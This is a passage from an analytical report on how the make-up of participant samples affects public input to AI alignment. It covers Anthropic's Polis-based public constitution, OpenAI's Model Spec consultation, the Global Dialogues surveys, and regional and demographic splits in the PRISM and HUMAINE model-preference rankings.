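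With 85% agreement in both groups, the standard error of a statement's score is about 0.054, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.11. A statement whose true score was at the cut-off could easily score anywhere from 0.62 to 0.83. The median statement scored 0.70, so the cut-off was near the middle of the ranking. A second sample with the same composition would therefore probably have selected a noticeably different list of statements. The list of ideas would have changed less, because participants had submitted many of them in several versions.

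Polis also distributes votes unevenly. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and reconstructed the formula that determines which statement a participant sees next. In the version intended for 2018 to 2025, a statement with ten votes, all in agreement, has 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements, other things being equal. If Anthropic's modified version of Polis kept this formula, whoever logged in first strongly influenced which statements others saw. This would not have changed the agreement rates directly, but statements the early voters disliked would have received fewer votes and so less reliable scores.

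### The public constitution and Anthropic's

Anthropic's constitution had 58 principles, which staff drew from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, industry guidelines and their own experience. Huang and colleagues labelled the principles in both documents by hand and found roughly 50% overlap in concepts.

The public constitution puts more weight on objectivity than Anthropic's does. It favours facts over opinion and balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation. It also has principles on accessibility for people with disabilities and on choosing the most creative response, neither of which has a close match in Anthropic's list. Over half of the public principles encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's focus more on preventing bad behaviour. Only Anthropic's list includes principles about being unobjectionable to children and not giving an impression of medical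 authority.

Four of Anthropic's principles concern offending non-Western audiences or people from less industrialized, rich or capitalistic nations. The organisers gave the sample a similar seed statement, that the AI should be "respectful of non-Western perspectives", but it did not reach the constitution. The all-American sample is an obvious possible reason, and this is perhaps the project's best candidate for an effect of sample composition. But the cut-off was so high that the statement may have won a comfortable majority and still failed, and nobody has run the same vote in a non-Western country.

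To compare the constitutions in practice, Huang and colleagues trained two models with Constitutional AI, changing only the constitution. In Constitutional AI, a grader model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and its choices become training data. The table gives the models' scores on two standard tests of ability and their ratings from people who chatted with them.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
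|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU, % correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K, % correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

A lead of 22 Elo points is small, equivalent to an expected win rate of about 53%. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant in their 2024 paper, but their 2023 account of the project reports no significant difference in harmlessness.

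The clearest difference was in social bias. On BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, especially disability status and physical appearance. Its answers to political survey questions were also 2 to 3 points less similar to those of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused more often to give an opinion. But it answered questions about factual controversies more fully. It explained at length that the moon landings were real, whereas the other model declined to take a view.

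This shows that a different constitution can produce a somewhat different model. It is weak evidence about sample composition, because the constitutions differed in too many other ways. A thousand people wrote the public constitution by submitting and voting on short statements, while a small group of Anthropic employees compiled the other from existing documents. The public version had duplicates removed, while Anthropic's uses the word "harmless" six times. If Anthropic's employees had used the Polis process, they might well have produced a list much closer to the public's. Comparing two publics that used the same procedure, or demographic groups within the sample, would give stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, citing privacy and the risk of seeming to speak for particular groups.

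Anthropic no longer uses the kind of constitution that served as the baseline. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company was moving from a simple list of principles to explaining why Claude should act in certain ways, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the new approach. Researchers still use the public's 75 principles. For instance, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses them as the standard for judging models trained on ratings from different panels.

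### When the size of an opinion group decides

Two of the rejected statements contradict each other. One would have the AI "prioritize the interests of the collective or common good over individual preferences or rights", and the other would have it "prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". Huang and colleagues excluded both because the opinion groups did not agree on them.

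Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller supported the collective statement, and that the figures were the other way round for the individual one. The larger group made up about 65% of the sample, so overall support would be

$$0.65\times70+0.35\times30=56\%$$

for the collective statement and 44% for the individual one. Under majority rule the constitution would put the common good first. If the groups had swapped sizes, it would put individual liberty first. This would be a reversal on a fundamental question, with nobody changing their mind. Under group-aware consensus, both statements would fail either way, with a score of 0.21.

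The scores limit how often this could have happened. Neither group's agreement can exceed 100%, so a product of 0.723 requires at least 72.3% agreement in each group. Every statement behind the 75 principles would therefore have won a simple majority in any mixture of the two groups. If a statement's majority depends on the mixture, less than half of one group must agree with it, which puts its product below 0.5. Since the median was 0.70, fewer than half of the 275 statements can have depended on the mixture, and probably far fewer. Under a majority rule, group size could have decided which contested statements were added to the constitution, but it could not have removed any of the current principles.

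The drawback of this protection is that each opinion group gets something close to a veto, so a lot depends on how the software groups people. In another invented case, a rule has 20% support among 5% of participants and 95% support among everyone else, which makes 91% overall. If the software places the dissenters in a larger group that makes up 35% of the sample, that group's support is still 84%, and the rule passes with a score of 0.95 × 0.84 = 0.80. If it puts them in a third group of their own, the rule fails with a score of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.18. Recruiting a few more people who share an unusual opinion could therefore have no effect or a very large one.

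The number of groups also depends on how Polis calculates it. Polis can report between two and five, and its calculation starts from the groups it found earlier in the conversation. When Gelauff recalculated the number from the final votes alone, the result matched Polis's in 70 of 112 conversations. In 33 of the other 42, the recalculation found more groups. Polis found two groups in Anthropic's project, by far its most common result, but another defensible analysis of the same votes might have found three and ranked the statements differently.

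Small samples make the rule even more erratic. *Community Voices on AI* (Civic AI Conference, 2026) describes a conference in Oxford where 61 participants cast 551 votes on 20 statements and fell into three opinion groups. That is about nine votes per group on each statement, so one person could move a group's agreement rate by 11 points. Some statements still had too much support for one vote to change the outcome. For example, 97% agreed that people should always be able to reach a real person when dealing with government services, and nobody disagreed.

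A minority might prefer a place in the constitution to a veto over it. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that Polis's main way of ranking statements amounts to approval voting, which lets a majority fill every place. It examines rules that satisfy "justified representation", meaning that if a large enough group agrees on a statement, the final list must include something its members approve of. A long constitution can easily meet this requirement, because almost everyone approves of a principle such as honesty. Stronger rules would give groups places in proportion to their size, but then sample composition would matter again. A proportional rule might also admit both the contradictory statements and leave the model to reconcile them.

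The Collective Intelligence Project still uses the veto-like version of group-aware consensus. Its *Community Models* framework, which lets any community write a constitution for an open-source model, uses it to prevent 51% of participants from overruling the other 49%.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a public consultation on the Model Spec, the document containing the company's rules for its models. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the US, and the rest in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

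Participants each ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, but did not read or vote on the Model Spec. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to each prompt to cover a range of realistic opinions, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec so that OpenAI could compare the public's preferences with its own rules.

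People and the ranking model agreed about 80% of the time. They agreed often on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret. It is probably the share of answer pairs that both ranked in the same order, in which case chance alone would give 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have agreed with people partly for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec.

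OpenAI turned the largest disagreements into proposed amendments, some written by a researcher and others by a reasoning model tasked with finding changes that would improve agreement with the participants. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They also considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as mass political persuasion. OpenAI says it was least likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news item, mentions updated guidelines on political content. Participants never voted on the final amendments. A different sample could have changed which proposals reached the reviewers, but the reviewers decided which ones to adopt.

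The consultation gives no results by country or demographic group. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and left disagreements among them, including what it calls cultural divides, to future research. Large divides could exist even with average agreement of 80%. If participants from a country with 5% of the sample agreed with the Model Spec only 40% of the time, the average would still be 80% if the others agreed 82% of the time.

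The company has released the data, so other researchers can look for differences, but the sample limits what they could find. A third of participants were in the US, and the other 18 countries averaged about 37 each. Even if all 37 had answered the same question, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points for one country and about 23 for the difference between two. Comparing the US with all the other countries combined would reduce the margin to about 7 points, but it would treat Kenya, Japan and the Netherlands as a single group. The actual margins would be larger than these, because each participant saw at most 20 prompts.

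### Worldwide samples in Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues are repeated surveys of people around the world about AI. One round surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries, using what the project describes as a stratified representative sample. That averages about 14 people per country, which is too few to compare countries but enough for a rough comparison of regions. If the sample were split equally among six regions, the margin of error for the difference between two of them would be about 11 percentage points.

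The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 54% of respondents find AI companions acceptable for lonely people and 17% find AI romantic partners acceptable. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in a round on AI agents, nearly half of respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders primarily accountable rather than users or regulators.

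These percentages are worldwide, so they can't establish that any region would have reached a different result. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* refers readers to the full index report for regional breakdowns. The choice of regions would matter most for AI companions, where support is only four points above 50%. If a region with a fifth of the respondents supported companions at more than 70%, leaving it out would turn the majority into a minority. The rejection of romantic partners is much less likely to depend on the choice of regions. Even if a region of that size narrowly accepted them, support elsewhere would have to be below 9% to give an overall figure of 17%.

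Support for stricter rules is close to half, so modest regional differences could also decide whether a majority favors them. However, "stricter than ordinary apps" would mean different things in countries with different laws. The eighth Global Dialogue shifted to how to share the wealth that AI creates, which is more a matter of economic policy than of how AI should behave.

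## Regional and demographic splits in the PRISM ratings

OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project reported their findings mainly for all participants combined. PRISM, a public dataset of preference ratings, links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so anyone can add or drop groups and see whether the ranking of AI models changes. Kirk and colleagues, who built the dataset, did this for world regions and for groups defined by sex, ethnicity and age.

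The PRISM researchers collected the ratings between 22 November and 22 December 2023, for 21 models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rankings are out of date. The study design is still useful, and researchers still use the dataset. Sana and colleagues, for instance, later trained models on the whole PRISM pool and on its US-representative subset.

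### Who took part and what they rated

The 1,500 participants came from Prolific and all spoke English. They were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Everyone filled in a survey about themselves and how they wanted AI to behave, and 1,396 went on to have a total of 8,011 conversations with the models.

In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening prompt and saw answers from up to four models, chosen at random. They rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display the number, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The rankings use only the opening ratings, because different models answered the same prompt only in the opening turn.

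Participants chose their own topics but were instructed to have two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country.

Prolific supplied samples of 341 people in the UK and 386 in the US, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The match was imperfect, especially in the US, where the sample had too many white and middle-aged people. Kirk and colleagues could improve it only by leaving people out, which reduced the samples to 243 in the UK and 230 in the US. They did not match the samples on politics, education or income. Elsewhere, they set quotas by country to stop those with the most Prolific workers from dominating, and balanced men and women where they could.

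The regional comparisons go by country of birth.

| Region of birth | Participants | Largest countries within it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | |
| Europe without the UK | 313 | Spain (19), six others with 17 or 16 each |
| United Kingdom | 292 | |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | Mexico (69), Chile (63) |
| Australia and New Zealand | 129 | Australia (65), New Zealand (64) |
| Africa | 118 | South Africa (91), Nigeria (19) |
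| Asia | 60 | India, Japan and South Korea (9 each) |
| Middle East | 50 | Israel (47) |
| Canada | 50 | |

Some of PRISM's regional labels are misleading. More than three quarters of the African participants were born in South Africa, and nearly all of the Middle Eastern participants were born in Israel. The Asian group consists mostly of English-speaking emigrants. At least 40 of the 60 participants born in Asia lived elsewhere, since only 18 participants lived in Asia, 11 in Japan and seven in South Korea.

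### How pairwise wins become a ranking

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using Pairwise Rank Centrality, a method related to the PageRank algorithm that Google developed for ranking web pages. Averaging the scores would have been simpler, but people use a slider differently, so a model that happened to be scored by generous raters would have looked better than it was.

1. Split each set of four ratings into six contests between two models. A model wins a contest if its score is more than 5 points higher. A smaller gap is a tie and counts as a win for both.
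2. For each pair of models, calculate the share of contests that each one won. Every model starts with one imaginary win, which stops a share based on very few contests from reaching 0% or 100%.
3. Imagine a walker who starts at any model. At each step, pick one of the other models at random as a challenger. The walker moves to the challenger with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model, and otherwise stays put.
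4. Let the walk continue indefinitely. Each model's score is the share of time the walker spends there.

With $m$ models, let $p_{ij}$ be the share of contests that model *j* wins against model *i*. The probability of moving from *i* to *j* in one step, and the long-run scores $\pi$, are

$$P_{ij}=\frac{p_{ij}}{m-1}\quad(i\neq j),\qquad \pi_j=\sum_i \pi_i P_{ij}$$

where $P_{ii}$ is the remaining probability of staying at *i*, and the scores add up to 1.

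In an invented example with three models, A beats B in 60% of their contests and C in 80%, and B beats C in 70%. A walker at A faces B as the challenger half the time and then moves to B with probability 0.4, B's win rate against A, so the chance of moving from A to B in one step is 0.2. Calculating the other moves the same way gives long-run scores of about 52% for A, 34% for B and 14% for C.

A win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one, because the walker spends more time at strong models and so has more chances to move from them to the winner. The order of the contests and the number of times a model appears don't affect its score, except through chance. Not depending on the number of appearances was useful because some models regularly failed to answer in time.

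Sample composition affects the scores through the shares $p_{ij}$. Each share is an average of the regions' win rates, weighted by how many contests each region supplied.

The choice of ranking method made little difference at the top and bottom of the ranking, and most of the movement was in the middle. Kirk and colleagues compared several alternatives, including Elo ratings, average win rates and average scores, and found rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.8 and 1.0. With 21 models, a τ of 0.8 means that 21 of the 210 pairs are in the opposite order.

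### How far the models moved between regions

The main ranking uses 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, each of whom had equal numbers of the three types of conversation. Kirk and colleagues recalculated it using participants from one region at a time. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among US participants than in the full sample. Meta's llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia, and Mistral's mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa.

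A shift of seven places in a ranking of 21 models is large, but these changes in order don't establish a reversal. Cohere's Command model had the highest average win rate in the full dataset, at 71%, and changes lower in the ranking would not matter to a developer who only wanted the top model.

Some movement would also occur by chance, and the regional shifts were published without margins of error. To show how much rankings vary from sampling alone, Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from the whole pool 1,000 times. The scores were noisy enough to spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. The number of contests explains this noise. The table gives the averages for random samples of different sizes, with a 95% margin for the win rate within one pair of models, calculated as if the contests were independent.

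| People in the sample | Contests per pair of models | People who rated each model | Margin for one pair's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,246 | 168 | 791 | ±8 points |
| 500 | 67 | 317 | ±12 points |
| 100 | 14 | 63 | ±26 points |
| 50 | 7 | 32 | ±37 points |

If every region lost the same proportion of people when the researchers balanced the conversation types, the rankings are based on about 280 people in the US, about 100 in Africa and about 50 in Asia.

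A model's rank depends on comparisons with all 20 other models, so it is more stable than the result for any single pair. The standard error of a model's average win rate is roughly 4 points in a sample of 100 and 5 points in a sample of 50. If the models' true win rates were evenly spaced between 30% and 70%, or 2 points apart, chance would typically move a model by about two places in the African ranking and three in the Asian one.

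A seven-place move would still be unusual for any particular model, but each regional ranking contains 21 models, and the reported shifts are among the largest. Under the same assumptions, at least one model would move seven places or more by chance about a third of the time in the Asian ranking, but only a few percent of the time in the African one. A four-place move in the US ranking would occur by chance less than one time in ten. The evidence is therefore strongest for the African shift and very weak for the Asian one. It would be weaker for all three if the models in the middle were less than 2 points apart, as they may well have been.

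Averaging the shifts of all the models avoids picking out extremes. Petrova and colleagues did this and found an average shift of 2.8 places across age groups.

Ratings are noisy mainly because individuals disagree so much. In 40 cases, two or more participants wrote the same prompt and received identical answers, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. Three people scored the same reply to "Hello" at 1, 24 and 100. Each person's own ratings were much more consistent. In the 44 cases where someone rated identical answers to the same prompt, the median difference was 1 point and the average was 5.8.

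*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 pairs of PRISM ratings in which the same person scored identical answers from the same model 15 to 90 points apart. The analysis selected pairs at least 15 points apart, so it shows that people are sometimes very inconsistent, but not that they usually are.

### The effect of what people talked about

Rankings also depended on the type of conversation. The open model zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while claude-2 did the opposite. Refusals may be part of the reason, since Kirk and colleagues found that answers containing a refusal scored 9 points lower after adjusting for length and formatting. But the style features they measured together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. OpenAI's models also did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, the volunteer leaderboard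 now called LMArena, where people ask more about coding and other practical tasks.

Giving everyone the same mix of conversation types removes only part of this effect from the regional comparison, because people from different groups still brought up different subjects within each type. Women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. In the statistical analysis of who raised which topic, 11% of the coefficients were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%.

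Topics could therefore account for some of the regional shifts, such as palm-2's lower rank in the US.

Kirk and colleagues argue that people from different backgrounds ask about enough of the same subjects to reduce this concern. They grouped prompts that were nearly identical in meaning, and 84% of the groups were at least as diverse as a random selection of participants. In one group, 14 people asked whether God exists, half of them religious and half not. However, the groups contained only about 1,000 of the 8,011 prompts. The overlap also doesn't correct the regional rankings, which still include prompts that people in other regions never asked. Comparing regions on identical answers would be a better test, but there are only 40 such cases, which is far too few.

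### Panels that choose for other people

Different rankings matter most when one group's favourite model is imposed on another group. The ideal way to study this would be to train a separate model on each group's feedback and test how much everyone else liked it. Kirk and colleagues used a simpler method, in which panels picked a favourite from the 21 existing models. They did this separately for the US and the UK.

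1. Draw a panel at random from the national sample. Some panels have 10, 20, 50 or 100 members from the whole sample. Others have 100 members who are all men, all white, or all aged 45 or over.
2. Average the panel's opening ratings of each model, and choose the model with the highest average.
3. Find the average rating of the chosen model in the whole national sample, and separately among people who are not men, not white, or under 45. This is the group's "welfare" under the panel's choice.
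4. Repeat with many new panels. Each type of panel then has a distribution of outcomes for each group.

They also ran a version that ignored the size of the ratings and counted only how often each model was rated highest when a participant saw it.

To compare two types of panel, Kirk and colleagues used first-order stochastic dominance. One type dominates another if, whatever minimum rating one sets, it is at least as likely to deliver a model that reaches it. In symbols, if $F_A(t)$ is the probability that a panel of type A produces welfare of *t* or less, then A dominates B when

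$$F_A(t)\le F_B(t)\quad\text{for every } t$$

Suppose that in 80% of draws, large panels choose a model the public rates at 65, and in the rest they choose one rated at 60, while small panels choose each model half the time. Both types always choose a model rated at least 60, but large panels are more likely to choose the one rated at 65, so they dominate. If small panels occasionally found a model rated at 70, neither type would dominate, even though large panels might still be better on average. Dominance is therefore a strict test, and it doesn't depend on how much risk people are willing to take. But it doesn't measure the size of the advantage, which could be a fraction of a point.

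Larger representative panels appeared to dominate smaller ones, because small panels more often picked a model the public liked less. Panels of 100 representative Americans also dominated panels of 100 American men on welfare across the whole US sample. Limiting a panel to one group tended to leave people outside that group worse off.

Panels of 100 white people were an exception. They appeared to choose better for the US sample as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but they chose worse for non-white people.

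It may seem odd that an unrepresentative panel can serve the whole population better than a representative one of the same size. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 60% of the population is white. White people rate model 1 higher than model 2 by 6 points on average, and everyone else rates it lower by 1.5 points. In the whole population, model 1 leads by

$$0.6\times6-0.4\times1.5=3\text{ points}$$

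If the lead measured by a panel of 100 has a standard error of 5 points, a representative panel will choose model 1 in about 73% of draws and a white panel in about 88%. The white panel chooses model 1, the population's favourite, more reliably because its members prefer it more strongly. Non-white people prefer model 2, so they get their favourite less often with a white panel than with a representative one. The average effects of using a white panel are tiny, a gain of about half a point for the population and a loss of about a quarter of a point for non-white people.

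The population average can thus improve while a minority does worse, and an organiser who checked only the average would see no reason to include the minority. In this example, a larger representative panel would reduce the noise and so remove most of the white panel's advantage.

However, the experiment probably overstates the harm to people outside the panel, because the panels and the people whose ratings determine welfare come from the same small national sample. Even if American men and women had identical tastes, a hundred or so of each would rate some models differently by chance. A panel of men would reproduce the chance pattern in the men's ratings, while a representative panel would reproduce the pattern in the whole sample, which includes the women. The representative panel would then seem to serve women better even though their tastes were the same as men's. Kirk and colleagues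 acknowledge that small, noisy subgroups could account for some of the differences.

Results in the UK were similar, but they do not rule out the bias, which would arise there too. Splitting the sample into two arbitrary halves and repeating the experiment would show how much of the effect is due to chance. The bias does not explain why white panels did better for the US sample as a whole, because it would favour representative panels. Topics could also contribute, since a panel may choose the model that best handles its members' favourite subjects.

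When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random, they gave it the top rating at most 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred one of the other three more often than not. The probability of preferring it to all 20 rivals can only be lower, so no model was the first choice of most Americans. This leaves plenty of room for a different sample to pick a different winner, but it is not evidence of a split between groups, because the figure would be just as low if tastes varied from person to person with no relation to sex, ethnicity or age.

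### Who was missing

PRISM's participants were online workers who chose a paid task about AI. Half were under 35 years old, 65% were white and 59% had a university degree. More than three quarters had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT directly, only a year after ChatGPT's release.

Outside the UK and the US, Prolific's membership limited what quotas could achieve. All 6,584 Prolific workers in Africa who met the entry requirements lived in South Africa. Nobody in the sample lived in India, China or Nigeria. Requiring English probably also narrowed the differences between regions, because people who are fluent in English and work online for foreign researchers are likely to have more in common with Americans and Britons than their neighbours do. PRISM may therefore understate cultural differences, although noise in its small regional groups can make particular shifts look too large.

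### Later analyses of the same people and ratings

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed about 7,500 of PRISM's ratings of how safe the chatbot was. They used a multilevel model to separate stable differences between raters from differences between conversations. They then tested how much of the variation between raters they could explain with demographics (age, gender and ethnicity) or with cultural zones, which are groups of countries with similar values in the World Values Survey.

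Demographics and cultural zones both had statistically significant but small effects on the ratings. Demographics reduced the unexplained variance between raters by 2.73%, and cultural zones reduced it by 1.42%. Adding the zones to a model that already included demographics reduced it by a further 1.11%. If raters' average scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the first two reductions would correspond to standard deviations of about 1.7 points between demographic groups and about 1.2 points between zones.

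This supports group differences in PRISM but makes it less likely that they are large. It doesn't rule out the regional shifts in the rankings, because a group can be no harsher than others overall and still dislike one model. The analysis also can't compare groups on the same material, since participants rated only their own conversations. Saakyan and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effects of age, gender or ethnicity varied between cultural zones in PRISM.

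*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2025 follow-up with 530 returning participants from 52 countries. Although they used AI far more than they had two years earlier, 92% agreed that the description they wrote in 2023 of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. The survey answers therefore seem fairly durable, at least among those who returned.

People's judgements of particular models were less stable. Participants talked to four models at once, then rated and ranked them. The ratings and the ranking produced the same favourite in only 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. In almost a third of trials, the same participant's favourite depended on how the researchers asked the question, even at the same point in the same conversation. Such inconsistencies can average out in a large sample, but they can distort the results much more in a regional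 group of 50 or 100 people.

The follow-up also suggests that a person's history predicts their preferences better than demographic traits do. Models that received only a description of the user, including details such as age, gender and employment, had an average rating of 52 out of 100. Models that also received a summary of the person's past ratings and conversations averaged 59. Training a model on each person's own ratings added only about 1.5 points compared with training on everyone's pooled ratings, so people across the pool seem to have wanted much the same things.

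*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) searched the participants' written descriptions for links between demographics and the values they mentioned. It presents the search as a way to generate hypotheses, so any pattern would need testing on new participants.

PRISM may also hide some disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested whether four training methods could learn different cultural preferences, such as for traditional or secular values, from PRISM's opening ratings. The methods did poorly because the models' answers were too similar. If all four answers to a question about religion take the same cautious, secular tone, a traditional and a secular participant may rate them much the same, even if they would have preferred different answers. A small difference between groups in PRISM could therefore reflect the narrow range of answers as well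 as genuine agreement.

Newer datasets have far more material from countries that PRISM barely covers. Nine PRISM participants were born in India and one in Brazil. *PLURAL* (2026), which describes one of the newer datasets, criticises PRISM for lacking diversity in values and tilting heavily towards Western countries. The PLURAL dataset has about 18,000 training examples each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has about 54,000 for India and 33,000 for Brazil after excluding prompts that participants did not write.

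## Model rankings from large samples stratified by age, ethnicity and politics

PRISM's regional rankings came from groups of roughly 50 to 280 people, so most of the shifts in rank were hard to tell from chance. HUMAINE, in which Petrova and colleagues compared 28 models, has about 2,000 comparisons from each group, and in one of those groups a different model came first.

### How HUMAINE collected its ratings

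Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 participants in the UK and the US through Prolific. They set recruitment targets for 22 overlapping groups, or strata: three age bands in each country (18–34, 35–54 and 55+), four ethnic groups in each country, three political affiliations in the US and five parties in the UK. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better model or declared a tie on each of five dimensions. Four of these came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated chatbots on 30 qualities. The researchers grouped qualities whose ratings rose and fell together, reducing the 30 to four dimensions: task performance and reasoning; communication style; fluidity of the interaction; and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth was the overall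 winner, and the rankings below use it unless another dimension is named.

An algorithm chose which models to compare, favouring pairs whose outcome was hard to predict. This gets more information from each vote, but it makes simple win rates misleading, because strong models mostly face other strong models.

Fewer than 23,404 different people may have taken part. In an earlier abstract, Petrova and colleagues reported 21,352 participants, the same as the number of completed comparisons reported in Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the company's account of the first release. People could take part more than once, so the figures may count sessions instead of people.

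### From votes to a ranking

Petrova and colleagues used a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model. Like the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, it gives each AI model a skill score, but it also allows for ties and for differences between groups of raters. AI model *i* has a baseline skill $\theta_i$, plus a small bonus or penalty for each group a rater belongs to. If $\Delta u_i$ is the sum of its adjustments for a rater's age, ethnicity and politics, its advantage over model *j* and its chance of winning are

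$$\eta=(\theta_i-\theta_j)+\frac{\Delta u_i-\Delta u_j}{\sqrt{3}},\qquad P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}$$

The chance of a tie is $\nu$ divided by the same denominator, so a larger $\nu$ means more ties. Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one.

Fairly small group adjustments can reverse the order of two models with similar skill. In an invented example, evenly matched models tie 10% of the time, and model A's baseline skill is 0.10 above model B's. A rater with no group adjustments then prefers A with probability 49.5% and B with probability 40.5%. If raters aged 18 to 34 give A a penalty of 0.10 and B a bonus of 0.15, A's advantage becomes 0.10 − 0.25/√3 = −0.04, and these raters prefer B by 47% to 43%.

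The model is hierarchical because it estimates all the adjustments for a trait together. It allows large age adjustments if the age groups differ consistently, and pulls the adjustments towards zero if they don't. This technique, called partial pooling, stops a small group's random variation from looking like a distinct preference.

The last step is post-stratification. For each AI model, Petrova and colleagues averaged the adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the census population, and added the result to the baseline skill. They did this separately for age, ethnicity and politics, but not for gender or education. Neither country's census includes a question about party politics, so the political weights presumably come from another source.

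Adding the adjustments together assumes, for example, that age has the same effect on Democrats as on Republicans. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates. The test is indirect because two groups can report ties equally often and still prefer different models. In the US, no tie rate for a pair of traits differed from the additive prediction by more than 2.0 points. With a few hundred comparisons per combination, chance could produce departures of that size. The largest UK departure was 8.5 points, in a breakdown of politics by ethnicity that included only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK.

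Dividing the sample by age, ethnicity and politics at once leaves a median of 105 observations per combination, too few to rank 28 models.

### How far the rankings moved

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek's chat model was second, followed by a close group that included Mistral's Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

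Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement as the absolute difference between each model's rank within a group and its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups.

Magistral Medium was the clearest example of a ranking that varied with age. It ranked first among Americans and second among Britons aged 18 to 34, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people and came first in the older groups in both countries. On these estimates, an organiser who recruited only young Americans would have named Magistral Medium the winner.

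Older participants also declared ties more often, in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for those aged 18 to 34. Sampling error would not readily explain this gap, but it is far too small to account for Magistral's fall.

The choice of question changed Magistral's rank as much as the choice of age group did. It ranked second on fluidity, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust, ethics and safety. Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on that last measure, so its ranking rests on far fewer decisive votes than the others. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely reveal these qualities. This is a serious limitation for an organiser who wants to know which model behaves best, rather than which is most pleasant to talk to.

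### Testing the reversal

Petrova and colleagues give intervals for the overall scores but not for the ranks within groups. They also give no noise baseline, such as the average shift between random groups of the same size. The 95.6% probability applies to the combined population, so it doesn't measure how likely Gemini or Magistral was to be the true favourite of young Americans.

In a stratum with 2,200 comparisons, each of the 28 models appears about 157 times, so its win rate has a standard error of about 4 points. If the models' true win rates were evenly spaced between 25% and 75%, errors of that size would typically move a model by roughly one to two places. Partial pooling should reduce this movement, because the estimates for one group also draw on everyone else's votes. Even so, the average shifts of 1.3 places for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics could be mostly noise.

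The shift for age is about twice as large, although the age groups were similar in size to the others, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because partial pooling removes less noise when it detects strong differences on a trait, but a real effect of age still seems likely.

Magistral's win over Gemini among young Americans is less certain. The main evidence for it is that Magistral also did well among young Britons and worse among older people in both countries, and these were separate groups of participants. Partial pooling also pulls each group towards the overall order, which makes a reversal less likely to appear by chance. But Petrova and colleagues chose Magistral to illustrate the age effect, so its shifts are presumably among the largest of the 28 models. With 22 groups, at least one surprising winner might well appear by chance.

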